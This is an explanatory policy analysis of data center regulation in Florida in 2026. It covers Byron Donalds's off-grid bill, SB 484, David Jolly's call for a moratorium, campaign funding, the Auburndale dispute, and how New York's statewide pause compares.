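Even if the 5,000 MW were a firm limit, it would be generous. Data centers that used all of it at a 90 percent load factor would consume as much electricity as about 3 million average Florida homes, more than a quarter of the state's residential customers.

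Donalds also spoke as if a rule already kept data centers at least a mile from residential neighborhoods. (He said they can't be "more than a mile away", presumably a slip.) Florida has no such rule, because SB 484 left out the House's proposed setbacks. In July, he had told the Associated Press that as governor he would focus on moving data centers away from population centers and making them more efficient. He would need the Legislature to pass a statewide one-mile requirement.

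Donalds's complaint about homework is hard to reconcile with SB 484, which orders a state study of large data centers that isn't due until July 2027. Lawmakers evidently thought there was more to learn, and most local moratoriums are meant to give officials time for the same kind of research.

### The bill to take data centers off the grid

Four days before the Clearwater event, Donalds introduced the *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in Congress. The bill would bar private companies from building, owning or operating a data center of 5 MW or more unless it got all its electricity from outside the electric grid and all its water from outside the public water system, including backup supplies. The requirement would start 180 days after the bill became law and would also cover data centers that were already running.

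That makes the bill much broader than SB 484, whose threshold is ten times as high. In southeast Florida it would cover Equinix's 17 MW data center in downtown Miami and Volico's 48 MW center in Deerfield Beach. Their owners would have about six months to build power plants and find private water, including for restrooms, or shut down. The bill has no exception for sites without room for a power plant, names no agency to enforce it, and sets no penalty for violations.

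Donalds deliberately included existing data centers in the bill. In his office's press release, *Donalds Introduces the Protecting Ratepayers Act*, he said the bill covers "all new and existing data centers" and that the country's "outdated energy grid" could not take on their demand without costing households money.

The bill's last section would turn President Donald Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. According to the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), seven technology companies accepted the pledge on March 4. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity.

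These promises are for data centers that use the grid. A center with no utility connection has no grid upgrade to pay for and no rate to negotiate, so the bill's off-grid rule would make most of the pledge irrelevant at sites of 5 MW or more.

| Measure | Data centers covered | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 484 | 50 MW or more | Grid power allowed; customers of investor-owned utilities must pay their full cost | Stricter permit process |
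| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Those of seven companies | Grid power allowed; companies pay for new supply and upgrades | No commitment |
| Protecting Ratepayers Act | 5 MW or more, new and existing | No grid power | No water from the public system |

Donalds sometimes described his goal in a way that fits the pledge better than the bill. *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying developers were "more than willing" to pick up utility costs if that let them build. But paying a utility's full costs is much easier than doing without the utility. Two weeks later, in the radio interview, he talked about data centers using Florida's spare grid power and paying for it, which his own bill would forbid. He also promised to keep SB 484, and that promise is probably a better guide than the bill to what he might do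 as governor.

The bill, H.R. 9777, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to *H.R. 9777 (119th)*, a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup. Another tracker, PRIA's *Protecting Ratepayers Act*, lists no cosponsors or votes. The bill will expire with the current Congress unless both chambers pass it by early January 2027. Donalds will then be governor, so another member would have to reintroduce it.

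Donalds's bill is easy to confuse with the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, which the same committee approved 52–0 on July 21, the day after he introduced his bill. H.R. 9340 would let data centers stay on the grid and would require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay for the electricity upgrades they need. The full House later passed it and sent it to the Senate, according to the National Association of Counties article *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*.

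Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI, but Donalds said states should be able to act because "it's so difficult getting good policy through" Congress, the Miami Herald reported.

### Would off-grid power protect electric bills?

Off-grid power would prevent one of the main risks to households, which is that they end up paying for a substation when the data center it was built for closes. If a data center never connects to the grid, the local utility doesn't build a substation for it.

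Off-grid data centers could still raise customers' electric bills. Most would probably burn natural gas, as DCIP Group plans to do in DeSoto County. A 1,000 MW center running at 90 percent of capacity on an efficient gas plant would burn roughly 150 million cubic feet a day. Florida's utilities also make most of their electricity from gas, nearly all of it piped in from other states. A few large data centers could compete with utilities for pipeline space and raise the fuel costs that utilities pass on to customers. One center would probably have little effect on the national price of gas.

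The Texas model by Zhou and colleagues only partly tests full separation, because its gas plants could not meet all of the data centers' demand and the centers still relied on the grid. Full separation should protect households from more of the increase in costs, but it would also require more equipment. A developer that ran a 350 MW center on 50 MW generators would need seven at full load, plus at least two spares in case one broke down while another was under repair. That is about 29 percent more capacity than the center uses.

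For existing data centers, the legislation could even raise other customers' electric bills. Suppose Volico's 48 MW center runs at a 50 percent load factor and pays 3 cents per kWh toward the fixed costs of plants and wires. It would use about 210 million kWh and contribute about $6.3 million a year. If it left the grid, most of the fixed costs would remain, and other customers would have to cover the $6.3 million.

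The same is true of a new data center that would have paid more than it cost to serve. For households, the best outcome is a data center that stays on the grid and reliably pays its full cost. SB 484 is meant to achieve this, but the result depends on the tariffs the PSC approves. Off-grid power is safer for households if they don't trust the PSC to set those tariffs well.

### Private wells and the shared aquifer

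The water rule in Donalds's bill limits where a data center gets its water, but not how much it uses. A center that pumped 5 million gallons a day from its own wells would comply, but the proposed Auburndale center would break the rule if it took its estimated 4,665 gallons a day from the city.

A data center with a private well would still draw on a shared supply, because cities and private owners across much of Florida pump from the same Floridan aquifer. In Polk County, it would use groundwater that regulators there already consider close to its limits. The rule would reduce the load on the city's treatment plant and pipes, which helps in a place like Haines City, where a project stalled because the city lacked water capacity. But it wouldn't reduce the demand on the aquifer unless the center also used less water.

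State permits are what actually limit pumping. By moving large data centers off city water, the bill would make more of them apply for their own permits, and SB 484 would then require a public hearing. That could be a real benefit, although water districts generally don't require individual permits for very small withdrawals.

It is less clear whether Donalds's bill would let data centers use reclaimed water, which normally comes from a public utility's treatment plant. SB 484 tells water districts to make large data centers use it where it is available and practical. Donalds's bill does not define "public water system". Under federal drinking water law, the term means a system that supplies water for people to drink, so pipes that carry treated wastewater might not count. If a court read the term more broadly, the bill would bar data centers from using the reclaimed water that SB 484 tells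 districts to require.

### Who could own the power plant?

Florida also restricts who may sell electricity. In *PW Ventures v. Nichols* (1988), a company wanted to build a power plant at Pratt & Whitney's industrial complex in Palm Beach County and sell the electricity to the engine maker. The PSC decided that this would make the company a public utility, even though it would have only one customer, and the Florida Supreme Court agreed. The court worried that such sales would take revenue from regulated utilities and leave their remaining customers to cover the fixed costs. Those customers would face the same problem if Volico's data center left the grid.

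The ruling doesn't stop a company from generating electricity for itself, so a technology company could own both a data center and the gas plant beside it. But the PSC could regulate developers as utilities if they build a campus, add a power plant and sell the electricity to tenants. These developers might have to let each tenant own its generators, or arrange for a regulated utility to supply the power.

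A federal law can override a conflicting state rule, but Donalds's bill doesn't mention state limits on selling electricity, and companies could comply with both by owning their power plants. *PW Ventures* would therefore hinder some developers but not block the policy. The case matters even if the bill fails, because any developer in Florida who promises to "bring their own power" has to decide who will own the plant.

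### David Jolly's proposed halt

Jolly, a former Republican congressman, told a rally in Lakeland on July 14 that he favored a moratorium, the same day Pasco adopted its own. A week later he formally called for a halt to new construction until the state had "a responsible plan" for protecting its water, workers and way of life.

Jolly gave no end date and did not list the laws that would satisfy him, so the halt he described could have lasted a few months or several years. He also gave no minimum size in megawatts. His statement referred to "AI data centers", but a developer may not know what customers will run in a colocation building. A statewide law would have to settle these points.

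The Ledger, a Lakeland newspaper, reported the three reasons he gave at the rally. He said Florida lacked the necessary environmental protections, partly because Republican governors had erased growth management rules from the 1980s. He said the jobs and economic benefits were "not worth the investment that we make". He also worried about privacy and safety as AI spreads.

The economic argument has some support, at least on permanent jobs, though it leaves out possible tax revenue. The environmental argument is also reasonable in part, since SB 484 covers water but sets no statewide rules on noise or distance from homes. But halting construction is a poor way to protect privacy, because Floridians would still use AI services that run on servers in other states, under the same privacy laws.

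Despite their attacks on each other, Donalds and Jolly both said that protections should come before data centers, and they disagreed about whether Florida already had those protections. On July 22 Jolly wrote on X, referring to data centers, that Donalds "wants to rush them onto pristine land while dismissing the consequences". Donalds replied that Florida law already ruled out any data center that failed to protect ratepayers and the environment. Jolly was closer to the truth on electric bills, because the PSC had not yet approved a new tariff under SB 484 when they argued in July, and the law will never cover about a quarter of Floridians.

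### Money from AI companies

Jolly and the Florida Democratic Party used data centers to attack Donalds throughout the race (Perry, 2026, *Debate about data centers emerges in Donalds-Jolly gubernatorial race*). Much of the attack was about money. A pro-AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, pledged $5 million to support Donalds (Jacksonville Today, 2026). Jolly's campaign said that data center interests had given nearly $5 million to Donalds's campaign and allied efforts. The two figures may largely describe the same money.

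Donalds also received dozens of contributions from AI companies, according to Putterman. The company behind the Fort Meade data center gave his campaign $10,000, The Ledger reported. That is a small amount for a statewide race, but the project still needed state permits.

By August, Donalds's campaign and political committee had together raised more than $100 million, according to his radio interviewer. The $5 million pledge was less than 5 percent of that. The interviewer also asked about $10 million from Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, but that gift isn't evidence of support from the data center industry.

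"I'm not bought and paid for by anybody," Donalds replied. He said campaign donations were a matter of free speech, that he told donors about his own plans instead of asking for theirs, and that his policies had hardly changed in 15 years.

The contributions don't prove that donors changed his mind, since an industry also gives to candidates who already agree with it. His bill would also impose a heavy cost on many data center owners, which a candidate trying only to please them would not propose. But opposing a statewide moratorium did match the industry's most basic interest in being allowed to build. Donalds told the Associated Press that protecting ratepayers was the best way to ease people's concerns and get data centers built.

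Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Brown that companies normally seek the best deal they can get from public utilities. He thought they were now offering to pay more because they feared being "run out of town or banned". If he is right, local moratoriums may have helped create the willingness to pay that Donalds described.

### Public opinion and the election

The radio interviewer told Donalds that as many as 70 percent of Americans oppose data centers near them, more than have historically opposed nuclear power plants. That figure is national and concerns nearby data centers, so it doesn't measure how many Florida voters wanted a statewide moratorium. A voter who opposes a nearby data center might accept a county ban or a rule that sends data centers to remote industrial land, and so could have supported either candidate.

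Donalds said he knew how people felt because he had visited 61 of Florida's 67 counties. He denied that voters had changed his view, saying the campaign had given him time to do more research. But his message became more cautious than his earlier remarks about Florida's available land.

Some claims from the other side were also exaggerated. Fishback said in February that a data center would raise electric bills by 30 or 40 percent, but PolitiFact found no public data showing increases that large. His figure of 500,000 gallons of water a day was within PolitiFact's range for a typical mid-sized data center, though a closed-loop center would use far less.

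Donalds won the Republican primary in August and defeated Jolly on November 3. The result was not a vote on data centers, because Donalds had Trump's endorsement and a large fundraising advantage, and voters were also considering taxes, immigration and other issues. Both candidates had promised to restrict data centers, so neither offered voters unrestricted building.

### The pledge and Auburndale

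After the election, Donalds made a stronger promise on X. "What I said on the campaign trail is my commitment," he wrote. "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." He added that Florida would protect water, electric bills and residential neighborhoods.

Taken literally, the pledge gives communities a veto but doesn't let them approve a project on their own. A data center that a city wants, such as Fort Meade's, would still have to satisfy the state on water and electricity. The pledge doesn't specify whether elected commissioners, residents at a hearing, or voters in a referendum would speak for a community.

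On November 12, Fishback, who had lost the primary, wrote a letter asking Donalds to tell the City Commission that he opposed the Auburndale data center, and to commit to using his full authority as governor to stop it. According to VoteWiser's *Fishback calls on Donalds to oppose Auburndale data center*, Fishback said that more than 500 residents had come to a workshop that week to oppose the project, and that more than 100 homes and two schools with about 1,300 students were within a mile of the site. If those distances are right, the site would fail the one-mile test that Donalds described in August.

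If the pledge refers to residents, there is a good case that it covers Auburndale. Aubrey Jewett, the University of Central Florida political scientist, told Commander that the turnout was "a pretty good indication" that most residents did not want the data center. Five hundred people is a large crowd for a city of 22,000, though a crowd at a hearing isn't a representative sample.

If the pledge refers to elected officials, Auburndale has not said no. In 2023, the city approved zoning that allows a data center, and its proposed moratorium would exempt the project. Vice Mayor Jordan Helms said after the workshop that the project had gone from concept to permit applications in 45 days, faster than any other he had seen. He thought the city might need to revisit its land-use rules but said that SB 180 restricted it from doing so until October 2027.

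A state law may prevent some local governments from rejecting data centers, which is a serious problem for Donalds's pledge to respect their decisions to do so. SB 484 may free Auburndale to write new rules for a 350 MW data center, but commissioners who read the laws as Helms does could decide they have no choice. A project with vested rights could also go ahead even if the city later opposed it. Donalds did not say whether his promise covers projects that a city approved before its residents objected.

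Craig Agranoff, a political professor at Florida Atlantic University, called Auburndale an early test for Donalds and said the pressure would come from balancing "tech and development backers who supported him" against local skepticism. Jewett said Donalds could already speak against the project, urge city officials to listen to residents, and suggest that he would get more involved after taking office. Jewett added that DeSantis could step in before then but might not in his last weeks as governor.

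Donalds's team did not immediately answer The Center Square, the news service that first reported the letter. Newsweek reported no reply after asking his campaign for comment on November 16 and both his campaign and his transition team the next day. By early December, Donalds did not appear to have taken a public position on the Auburndale project.

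## Would a statewide moratorium achieve more than county ones?

A statewide moratorium could stop projects that county moratoriums miss, especially those inside cities that want data centers. It would add less protection for electric bills and groundwater, because state agencies already regulate both across county lines. Only the Legislature clearly has the power to impose a full moratorium. A governor acting alone could slow some projects through state permits, but would have a weaker legal basis than New York's governor had.

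### Who could impose one in Florida

The Legislature could pass a moratorium as an ordinary law, with a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. The law could set any size threshold, freeze city and county approvals as well as state permits, and override zoning that already allows data centers. Because Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium, supporters might need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

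An executive order would be quicker but weaker. Jolly said he would issue a moratorium himself if elected (Perry, *David Jolly*, 2026). A Florida governor can direct state agencies but has no general power to suspend a statute or a city's zoning. In 2011 Governor Rick Scott ordered agencies to stop making new rules without his office's approval, and the Florida Supreme Court held in *Whiley v. Scott* that this intruded on powers the Legislature had given the agencies. Lawmakers strengthened the governor's control over agency heads the next year, so a court might now be more lenient, but an order would still have to comply with the statutes on permits.

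Under one of those statutes, a Florida agency generally has 90 days to approve or deny a complete application, and if it misses the deadline, the application counts as approved. So if a governor told the Department of Environmental Protection to hold data center applications for a year, developers could claim their permits by default after about three months.

Governors have broader powers in a declared emergency and can suspend some state procedures. An emergency lasts up to 60 days unless the governor renews it, and the Legislature can end it sooner. But lawmakers wrote these powers for hurricanes and similar threats, and a developer could argue persuasively that a data center with months of permitting ahead of it isn't an emergency.

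### What a governor could do about a project a city wants

Fishback asked Donalds to use the governor's full authority to stop the Auburndale data center. But a governor can do little where a city has already zoned the land, because Florida doesn't require state approval for data center sites.

An early version of House Bill 1007 would have required developers to get local approval after a public hearing, with notice to property owners within 10 miles, and then a second approval at the state level, according to The Capitolist's *Florida data centers would be curbed under legislative bill* (2026). The final law does not require the state-level approval.

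The governor appoints many of the people who decide on individual permits and rates, including the head of the Department of Environmental Protection, the boards of the water management districts and the members of the Public Service Commission. Appointees who share a governor's doubts about data centers may examine an application more closely. But they have to approve any application that meets the legal requirements, and a developer can challenge a refusal.

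The governor also sits with the three elected Cabinet members on the board that licenses large steam-driven power plants, which include the most efficient kind of gas plant. A gas-powered campus like the one proposed in DeSoto County might need that license.

These powers matter more in Fort Meade, where the developer still needed water and environmental permits, than in Auburndale, where the project would convert existing warehouses and use little water. In Auburndale, a governor would mostly have to rely on persuasion or call a special session to ask lawmakers for a new law.

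### New York's order

New York's Legislature passed a one-year moratorium bill on June 4, 2026, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On July 14, the day Pasco voted, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a pause by executive order.

New York's order relies on the state's environmental review law, which requires agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. According to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the Department of Public Service must prepare one review of data centers as a class. In the meantime, the Department of Environmental Conservation must hold most applications that were not complete by July 14. Florida has no general environmental review law like it, so a Florida governor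 couldn't use the same legal basis.

New York's pause covers the construction or expansion of data centers that can draw at least 50 MW. It exempts those used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. News reports usually say it lasts up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that this figure comes from the governor's office and that the order sets no limit of that kind.

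New York's order stops only "discretionary" state permits, those that require an agency to use its judgment. A project that needs only local approvals may therefore go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Earthjustice, which supports the moratorium, warned in the press release *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (readMedia, 2026) that even some of the largest data centers can avoid state permits, depending on where and how developers build them.

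| | New York's order | Pasco County's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 MW or more | Above 2.5 MW |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | Rezonings, site plans and building permits |
| Pending applications | Frozen unless complete by July 14 | Freeze is retroactive to May 27 |
| End | When the state finishes its review | After 12 months, unless extended |
| Main gap | Projects that need no such permit | Land inside cities |

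By early November, New York's order had delayed projects but produced few of the rules it was supposed to allow time to write. Developers had asked to connect more than 12,000 MW of data centers to the state's grid, Davis Wright Tremaine reported, although many such projects are never built. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. Those projects are probably a small share of the 12,000 MW, since the 1,200 MW project near Waco, Texas, was worth about $10 billion.

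In October, regulators were still working on a requirement that data centers supply their own energy or pay a premium for grid power, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). Hochul's announcement gave no rates or starting dates. The state was also due to give towns a guide to negotiating with developers by mid-September, but it still seemed to be working on one in October.

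On November 4, Earthjustice and 23 other groups told regulators that the planned review focused on grid connections and neglected bills, air, water and noise. New York City raised similar concerns. So nearly four months into the pause, officials were still deciding what to study. They must hold a technical conference by December 31 and publish a proposal on connecting large customers by February 12, 2027.

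Davis Wright Tremaine also questioned whether Hochul had the authority to suspend permit reviews by executive order. No court appears to have ruled on that.

### What New York's terms would stop in Florida

If Florida had adopted the same terms on July 14, the freeze would probably have covered two projects that county moratoriums did not stop. Fort Meade's data center still lacked state permits, and DCIP Group's campus in DeSoto County would almost certainly need an air permit for its gas plants.

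The statewide freeze might not have covered Auburndale's data center, because the conversion may need few state permits if the developer's water estimate is right and the city supplies the water. Pasco County's ordinance blocked David Miltenberger's 19.9 MW project, which would have been too small for the state freeze to cover.

A moratorium passed by the Legislature could go further than county ones by freezing local building permits in every city. Even then, the developer in Auburndale could claim a vested right to finish its project.

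### Do the costs cross county lines?

Progress Florida, an advocacy group, argues in its petition *Take Action* that data centers are "too big to be tackled piecemeal" and asks the Legislature for a statewide pause. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives a reason in its policy guide *Bans and Moratoriums*: when a data center connects to the grid in one city, bills can rise for every customer in the utility's region.

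This is a good argument when a data center doesn't pay its full cost. In the earlier example, a 100 MW center pays $24 million a year less than it costs to serve. If Duke spread that shortfall over its roughly two million Florida customers, each would pay about $12 more a year, even in a county that had banned data centers.

But the PSC could fix this without stopping construction by making the center pay the $24 million. This argument for a statewide pause therefore weakens as the PSC approves tariffs under SB 484. It remains stronger for city utilities and cooperatives, which the law doesn't cover.

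A pause could also cover a single utility's service area. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, stopped accepting new data center connections until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. This kind of pause protects the customers who would share the cost, without stopping projects elsewhere in the state.

Shared aquifers are a weaker reason for a statewide moratorium, because each water management district already covers many counties and can refuse a withdrawal that would harm wells in a neighboring county. A statewide pause would help mainly if the districts were granting permits too freely, or if a data center bought water that a city already had permission to pump.

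### Do developers move next door?

AI Now Institute warns that county moratoriums can push data centers into places with weaker protections. Its main example is a project by Elon Musk's company xAI that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line into Mississippi. The NAACP and other groups later sued xAI, alleging that it ran dozens of gas turbines at the Mississippi site without a permit and endangered families in both states (Daly and Condon, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, 2026).

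The example supports the claim that projects can move a short distance, but a moratorium across Tennessee wouldn't have prevented this one. The problem is smaller in Florida because the state's shape puts most of it far from any border a developer could cross, and a data center in Georgia would usually affect a different utility's customers.

There is little evidence so far that developers have moved between Florida counties to escape a moratorium. The developers that withdrew in Citrus and St. Lucie do not appear to have taken the same projects to neighboring counties. Auburndale and Fort Meade approved projects before Citrus adopted the first county moratorium, so those developers weren't escaping one either.

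Developers still have plenty of places to go. With at least 18 of Florida's 67 counties under a moratorium or ban, up to 49 counties have neither, and most cities remain open too. Projects could also arrive from elsewhere. Residents of Auburndale feared that restrictions in other states would send data centers to Florida, according to Bayron (2026), in *Could tech giants eye Florida for data centers after midterms?*

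### Can small governments negotiate on their own?

Hochul argued that small towns, some with only part-time employees, are at a disadvantage in bargaining with big technology companies, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers*. Fort Meade, which has about 5,000 residents, fits that description. It approved a $2.6 billion project, and the state's commerce secretary disputed the project's figures the next day. A city of that size can't consider spending up to $2 million on consultants, as Palm Beach County can.

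A small city may also accept weak terms because it badly needs the tax revenue, while people outside the city bear some of the burden.

The state could help without stopping construction. It could lend experts to small cities, publish a model ordinance or set minimum terms for development agreements. A pause would be more useful if that help took a year to arrive and cities signed long agreements in the meantime.

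### The case against a statewide pause

A city with empty industrial land and a small tax base may reasonably welcome a data center that a suburb would refuse. A statewide moratorium would overrule that city's elected officials and residents. Representative Kathy Castor, a Democrat from Tampa, said she didn't think anyone could "just stop everything now", according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

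South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a law that makes large data centers cover their own costs and lets local governments block them. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner called this the right model. Florida's combination of SB 484 and local zoning is fairly similar.

Local choice works less well when a data center also burdens neighbors who have no vote. Local choice can also coexist with a state pause. The town board of East Fishkill, New York, adopted its own three-year moratorium after a proposal for a 1,000 MW data center. Governor Kathy Hochul promised that data centers would go only where communities wanted them. Donalds made a similar promise after the election.

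Opponents can also point out that SB 484 already deals with electricity costs and water. That is a good argument against a blanket halt, but a weaker one against a narrower halt. For example, lawmakers could freeze only projects whose utility lacks a full-cost tariff, which would give city utilities and cooperatives a reason to adopt one.

Another objection is that investment would go elsewhere. Rob Simpson, who runs a business group in Syracuse, argued in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers* (2026) that a moratorium "cedes that ground" to other states and countries. Florida would lose mainly construction work and tax revenue. A one-year pause might only delay most of Auburndale's projected $1 billion in tax revenue by a year, but the city would get none of it if the developer left for Georgia. New York's pause is too recent to show which outcome is more likely.

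Some critics go further and claim that moratoriums help China take the lead in AI. This doesn't fit well with the worry that data centers will go to other states, since one that moves from Florida to Georgia is still in the United States.

Property owners might also demand compensation from the state, as they might from a county. A one-year statewide pause would probably survive a legal challenge, given how courts treated the Coral Springs and Lake Tahoe moratoriums, but a halt with no end date, like the one Jolly described, would be riskier. The state has more money to defend itself than a rural county does. The Legislature could exempt the pause from the Harris Act, a state law, but not from the US Constitution.

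A statewide moratorium could also weaken limits for people who want strict ones. Lawmakers could combine a state moratorium that has a 50 MW threshold with a ban on local moratoriums, which would let a 20 MW project apply in Clay County. The Legislature could then end the pause everywhere with a single vote. It has already restricted local rules with SB 180.

### What other states have done

Many states have considered a moratorium, but few have come close to adopting one. Lawmakers in nine states had proposed one by mid-May 2026 (Thompson and Richesin, 2026, *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*). S&P Global reported that by July 29 the Bipartisan Policy Center had counted 54 local moratoriums and at least 15 states that had considered a statewide one.

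Other counts use different definitions. Jones Day's July figure of more than 100 localities includes places that had only considered a moratorium. According to *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation* (Brown, 2026), more than 20 Florida counties and municipalities had voted to reject major data centers by July 20, and others had banned them for at least a year. Only 11 local moratoriums in Florida had clearly passed by late July, so Brown's figure probably includes preliminary votes and rejections of single projects. At least six more Florida counties have adopted moratoriums since July, so all these totals are now too low.

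Maine came closest to a statewide moratorium after New York. Its Legislature passed a bill to pause new projects until November 2027, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected Maine's moratorium to be the country's first. But Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

In Maryland, a statewide bill stalled in a House committee in February. Montgomery County, outside Washington, later adopted an 18-month moratorium on data centers of 25 MW or more. Maryland did pass a law in May requiring data centers to pay for their own energy upgrades.

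Utah's governor issued an order that prioritizes water, air quality and wildlife in data center development, according to KSL's *Cox signs new order for data center development after public outcry*. Some states have instead limited the reasons local governments can give for refusing a permit and required them to process applications faster, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

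On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator to verify and audit data centers as they go through the grid connection process, according to Florida State University College of Law. Beveridge & Diamond calls this a moratorium pending an audit. If projects can't move forward during the audit, developers face much the same delay as under a moratorium.

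An audit is well suited to identifying speculative projects in Florida, such as those with no named operator, before utilities build for them. Florida has no single grid operator like the one in Texas, so the PSC would probably have to collect the information from each utility.

Local opposition was stopping projects well before New York acted. The tracker Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Community Resistance Drives New Data Center Legislation* (2026). The count combines canceled projects with delayed ones, so it doesn't show how much construction local opposition prevented permanently.

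### Could Washington override a moratorium?

Congress could pass a law overriding state and local moratoriums but hasn't. President Trump criticized Hochul's order, Jones Day noted, and has issued orders to speed up federal permits for data centers. MultiState explains that those orders don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

Some members of Congress want to protect local control. U.S. Representative Barrett's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* would forbid federal agencies to override state or local land-use decisions about data centers on non-federal land. FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026) lists the bill's referral to committee on August 20 as the last action. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed limiting developers' ability to sue municipalities that reject their applications, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on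 the data center backlash* (2026).

Barrett's bill leaves out federal land, and local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government there. A data center on a military base in Florida might therefore go ahead despite a county or state moratorium.

Developers could also bring federal claims. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* predicts that some challenges will rely on the constitutional rule against state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce. A pause that treated Florida companies and out-of-state ones alike would be easier to defend.

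The Justice Department has already sided with a developer in one case, asking a court to dismiss the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi. That case concerns air pollution permits, so it wouldn't settle whether a state can pause construction.

### Florida's 2027 session

As of early December 2026, no bill for Florida's 2027 session appeared to propose a statewide pause. It is too early to conclude much from that, because the session doesn't begin until March 2 and a bill can be filed shortly before it is introduced. Senator Avila filed SB 484 only four days before the Senate introduced it (Florida Senate, 2026).

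A statewide moratorium passed in the spring could take effect as the first one-year county moratoriums expire in late May. It could last until lawmakers had read the state study, due on July 1, and written permanent rules in the 2028 session. But it might come too late for Auburndale, whose developer filed its conversion plans in November 2026.
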